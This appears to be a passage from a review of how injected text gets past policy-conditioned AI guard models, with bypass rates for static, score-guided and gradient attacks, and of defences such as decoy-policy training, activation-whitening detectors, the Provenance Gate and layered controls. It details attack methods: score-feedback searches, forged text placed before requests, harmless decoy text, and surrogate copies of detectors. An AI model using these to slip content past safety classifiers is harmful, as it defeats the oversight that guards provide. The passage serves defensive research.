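The broadest attack tried all 654 combinations in the benchmark's set of forgeries, with unfamiliar decoys and queries. It got only 4 of the 50 texts past the guard, with or without boundary tokens. A score-guided search made up to 300 attempts per text, keeping changes that lowered the score. It got 47 texts past the guard without boundary tokens and 34 past the guard with them. The third attack used the model's gradients to choose a string of tokens. Kanwat tried it on 20 texts, using only the guard without boundary tokens, and all 20 got through. Together, the three attacks got 49 of the 50 texts past that guard. The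 combined total for the guard with boundary tokens is at least 34, since Kanwat didn't run the gradient attack on it.

The same defence has a bypass rate of about 1% in the static test and at least 94% in the adaptive one. Trying hundreds of forgeries at random helped the attacker little, so the gain came from using the score as feedback.

In 34 of the 47 successful searches, the forged text came before the request. That order appeared in only 162 of the 10,000 attacked training examples and never in the static test. Every successful decoy also came from a collection of real user prompts, while the training decoys were stock sentences. The search changed the order and the decoys together, so nobody knows which mattered more. Training on this order and on decoys from real prompts would probably help, but a new search could then look for other gaps in the training.

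Boundary tokens made a clear difference only when the forgery came first, possibly because they mark where the untrusted text begins. But Kanwat tested only one trained guard of each kind, so the difference could also come from variation between training runs.

### When harmless text is enough

Kanwat repeated the search with every forged label and query removed, so it could add only harmless user prompts around the request. The restricted search cleared 35 of 50 texts on the original guard and 26 on the trained one. All 26 were among the 47 the full search had cleared.

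These 26 failures were unrelated to the policy's format. The added text contained no claims about the rules, no questions and no imitation of any part of the prompt. The guard had the right policy and only one document, yet it scored the request lower because of the added text. A conventional classifier that never sees a policy could make the same mistake, as could a fixed-taxonomy guard. Appending harmless text had often been enough to cause this mistake in Llama Guard 3, even without a search.

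Training helped against harmless text that the attacker hadn't selected. Each search began with a random candidate, which got 28% of texts past the original guard and 6% past the trained one. But the attacker made up most of this drop in success rate by choosing among up to 300 candidates.

The other 21 texts needed forged structure, at least within this budget, so the weakness in the format also remains. Replacing Shieldstral with a classifier that reads no policy would remove the forged tasks but might keep the weakness to harmless text. Such a classifier would need the same adaptive test before anyone could call it safer.

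The search assumes that the attacker sees a score. That is realistic for Shieldstral because anyone can download it, and Kanwat has also published the weights of a retrained version. An operator could train a private version and return only verdicts, which would make the search harder, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

### Training with decoy policies

A developer can also train the guard to choose carefully which policy to apply, instead of protecting the boundary around the content. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that judges an agent's behaviour using policies it picks from a library. The guard first sees short descriptions of the available policies, then requests up to five and receives their full text before judging.

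During training, the library held 15 to 35 policies, including an average of about nine fake ones. These decoys, which are unrelated to the planted documents in a forged task, were meant to stop the guard from choosing a policy by its position or number. For the same reason, the training also shuffled and renumbered the policies. By the end, the guard selected a decoy less than 1% of the time, although decoys made up nearly a third of the library. It retrieved the correct policy 98.5% of the time, up from 94.4% before reinforcement learning.

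The test with decoy policies is good evidence that the guard selects carefully among the developer's policies. It provides little evidence about attacks, because the decoys were in the trusted library and not in the content slot. Jiang and colleagues report no adaptive attack on the guard. Removing all the variation in the library lowered the average F1 score across six benchmarks only from 88.15% to 87.47%, but these scores don't measure resistance to injected text.

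The design might still help against policy redefinition, because the guard fetches the full rules from the developer's store just before it gives a verdict. An attacker can't edit that store but could write text that makes a lenient policy look relevant, so that the guard applies a genuine policy to the wrong case. Retrieving several policies at once should make this harder. A simple test would add a false description of the situation to an agent's record and count how often the guard stops retrieving the right policy.

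### Reading the activations instead of the answer

A guard's written verdict is an obvious target for injected text. Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, avoid it by measuring the model's internal activations. They use GPT-4o to write short conversations that follow or break each rule, and run them through an open model. From the compliant ones they compute the average activation $\mu$ at a chosen layer and a matrix $W$ that rescales the activations, a step called whitening. The score of a new conversation with activation $x$ is

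$$s = \lVert W(x - \mu) \rVert$$

and the detector reports a violation when $s$ is above a threshold. The score is a distance from normal behaviour that takes account of how much compliant conversations vary. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A conversation that lies 2 units from the average in both directions gets rescaled distances of 1 and 4, and a score of $\sqrt{1^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.1$. Almost all of that comes from the direction in which compliant conversations hardly differ.

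Rachmil and colleagues tested the detector with one fixed prompt injection that combined several known tricks. Its F1 score fell from 75.6% to 72.4%. The score for GPT-4o-mini, which read the policy and wrote a verdict, fell from 70.1% to 53.9%. The score for DynaGuard-8B, a guard fine-tuned to apply policies that users write, fell from 73.1% to 57.7%.

The attack is an odd test of whether harmful content can get past a guard. It told the evaluator to report a failure and redirected it to an obvious phishing message. Jiang and colleagues list "FAIL" as an unsafe verdict in DynaGuard's format, so the injected text may have pushed the guards towards flagging content, whereas someone with harmful content wants it to pass. The test gives no bypass rate, because F1 combines false positives and false negatives without showing which increased.

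Rachmil and colleagues do not report testing their detector against an adaptive attacker. The detector reads the model's activations, so there is no written answer to hijack, but the attacker's text still affects those activations. An attacker with access to the open model could generate similar compliant conversations, use them to build a rough copy of the detector, and search for text that lowers its score. The score-guided search against Shieldstral suggests that this attack would have some success.

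The threshold may also need recalibrating when the type of text changes. On real records of airline agents, the F1 score was 67% with the original threshold and 86% after recalibration with about 14 labeled examples. An attacker may therefore benefit from making a conversation look unlike the calibration data, even without targeting the detector directly.

### Deciding without the untrusted text

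The Provenance Gate, which Wang and colleagues designed for typed decision models, assumes that the application knows who wrote each part of a case. The case begins with a trusted record, and authorised sources may add facts later. Comments from anyone else carry no authority, and the gate doesn't try to judge their text.

The application queries the model once with everything included and once with the unauthorised comments removed. The gate returns the second decision. If the first differs, the comments must have caused the change, and the gate reports a possible attack. When no authorised source has added anything, the application already has the second decision from before the comments arrived, so the gate needs no extra query.

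The gate blocked all 75 replayed attacks on Jev, holding 74 changes and sending one borderline case to a person. Wang and colleagues didn't run an adaptive attack because they prove that the unauthorised comments can't affect the gate's output. Every query that determines the output leaves those comments out, so an attacker can't change the result by searching for more effective ones. This is a much better reason to skip the test than confidence in a model's judgment would be.

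The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input and that the application labels every source correctly. An attacker who can write into the trusted record or take over an authorised account defeats the gate. The gate can also be too cautious with a weak model. It wrongly held 45.5% of legitimate changes on the smallest model tested, compared with none on Jev.

A bigger problem for most guards is that they have to judge the untrusted text itself. If an application removes a user's message before asking whether it is harmful, the guard has nothing to assess. The gate works for Jev because the comments are optional additions to a record that somebody else wrote.

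This defence fits some agent guards better. Suppose an agent proposes a refund after reading a customer's email. The guard could check the refund against the policy and the shop's order record without seeing the email, so claims in the email couldn't affect the verdict. Wang and colleagues suggest that their gate would also work for tool calls, but they didn't test it there. Some decisions do need the email, for example when the policy depends on why the customer is returning something. A person would have to confirm that reason before the guard could use it.

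### Vendor responses

Kanwat reported the attack in October 2026 to the vendors of all five guards in the benchmark: Mistral, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba. None had replied when the paper appeared, and no public response was known by 7 October. The vendors had had at most a week to respond, so their silence isn't evidence of indifference, although an informal description of the attack had been public since September.

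Operators of Shieldstral can use the published retrained version without waiting for Mistral. Its bypass rate was 0.95% on the static test with unfamiliar decoys and queries, but it was trained with the same recipe that the score-guided search defeated. Kanwat trained no equivalent for gpt-oss-safeguard or ShieldGemma.

Wang and colleagues also reported their attack to TypeSafe, which makes Jev, and to the developers of the other models they attacked, but they mention no replies. They offered the Provenance Gate as a fix that operators can install themselves.

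### What other layers can add

Kanwat advises operators to train the guard and never to act on its verdict alone. How much a second layer helps depends on whether the same text can get past both layers.

Adding a second guard with a different input format should make attacks with forged tasks harder. Most forgeries with generic labels failed against Qwen3Guard, while many succeeded against Shieldstral. An attacker facing both would need text that imitates both formats, and Kanwat didn't test whether that works. Qwen3Guard alone flags 28% of the benchmark's harmless items, so blocking whatever either guard flags would block between 28% and 35% of them. McKenzie and colleagues showed that attackers can also defeat layers one at a time.

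The structure detector could be more useful as a trigger for review than as a block. It catches forged tasks in familiar styles, and a slower model or a person could then clear the harmless forms and chat logs it also flags. But the detector checks only for labels. In the search against the trained guard, harmless text alone was enough to get 26 of 50 requests past the guard, and most of those would presumably pass the detector too. The attacker would therefore still succeed about half the time with the detector added.

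For agents, the most dependable layers are those whose behaviour an attacker's text can't change. Jiang and colleagues recommend combining their guard with access control, logging and human oversight. If a payment system refuses any refund above a fixed amount, an attacker who fools the guard still can't exceed that amount. The string filter for known secrets held up for the same reason. Such limits require rules that a programmer can state exactly. The developer still needs a guard to judge questions such as whether a message is a threat, and the best-tested defence for a policy-conditioned guard failed on 47 of 50 texts.
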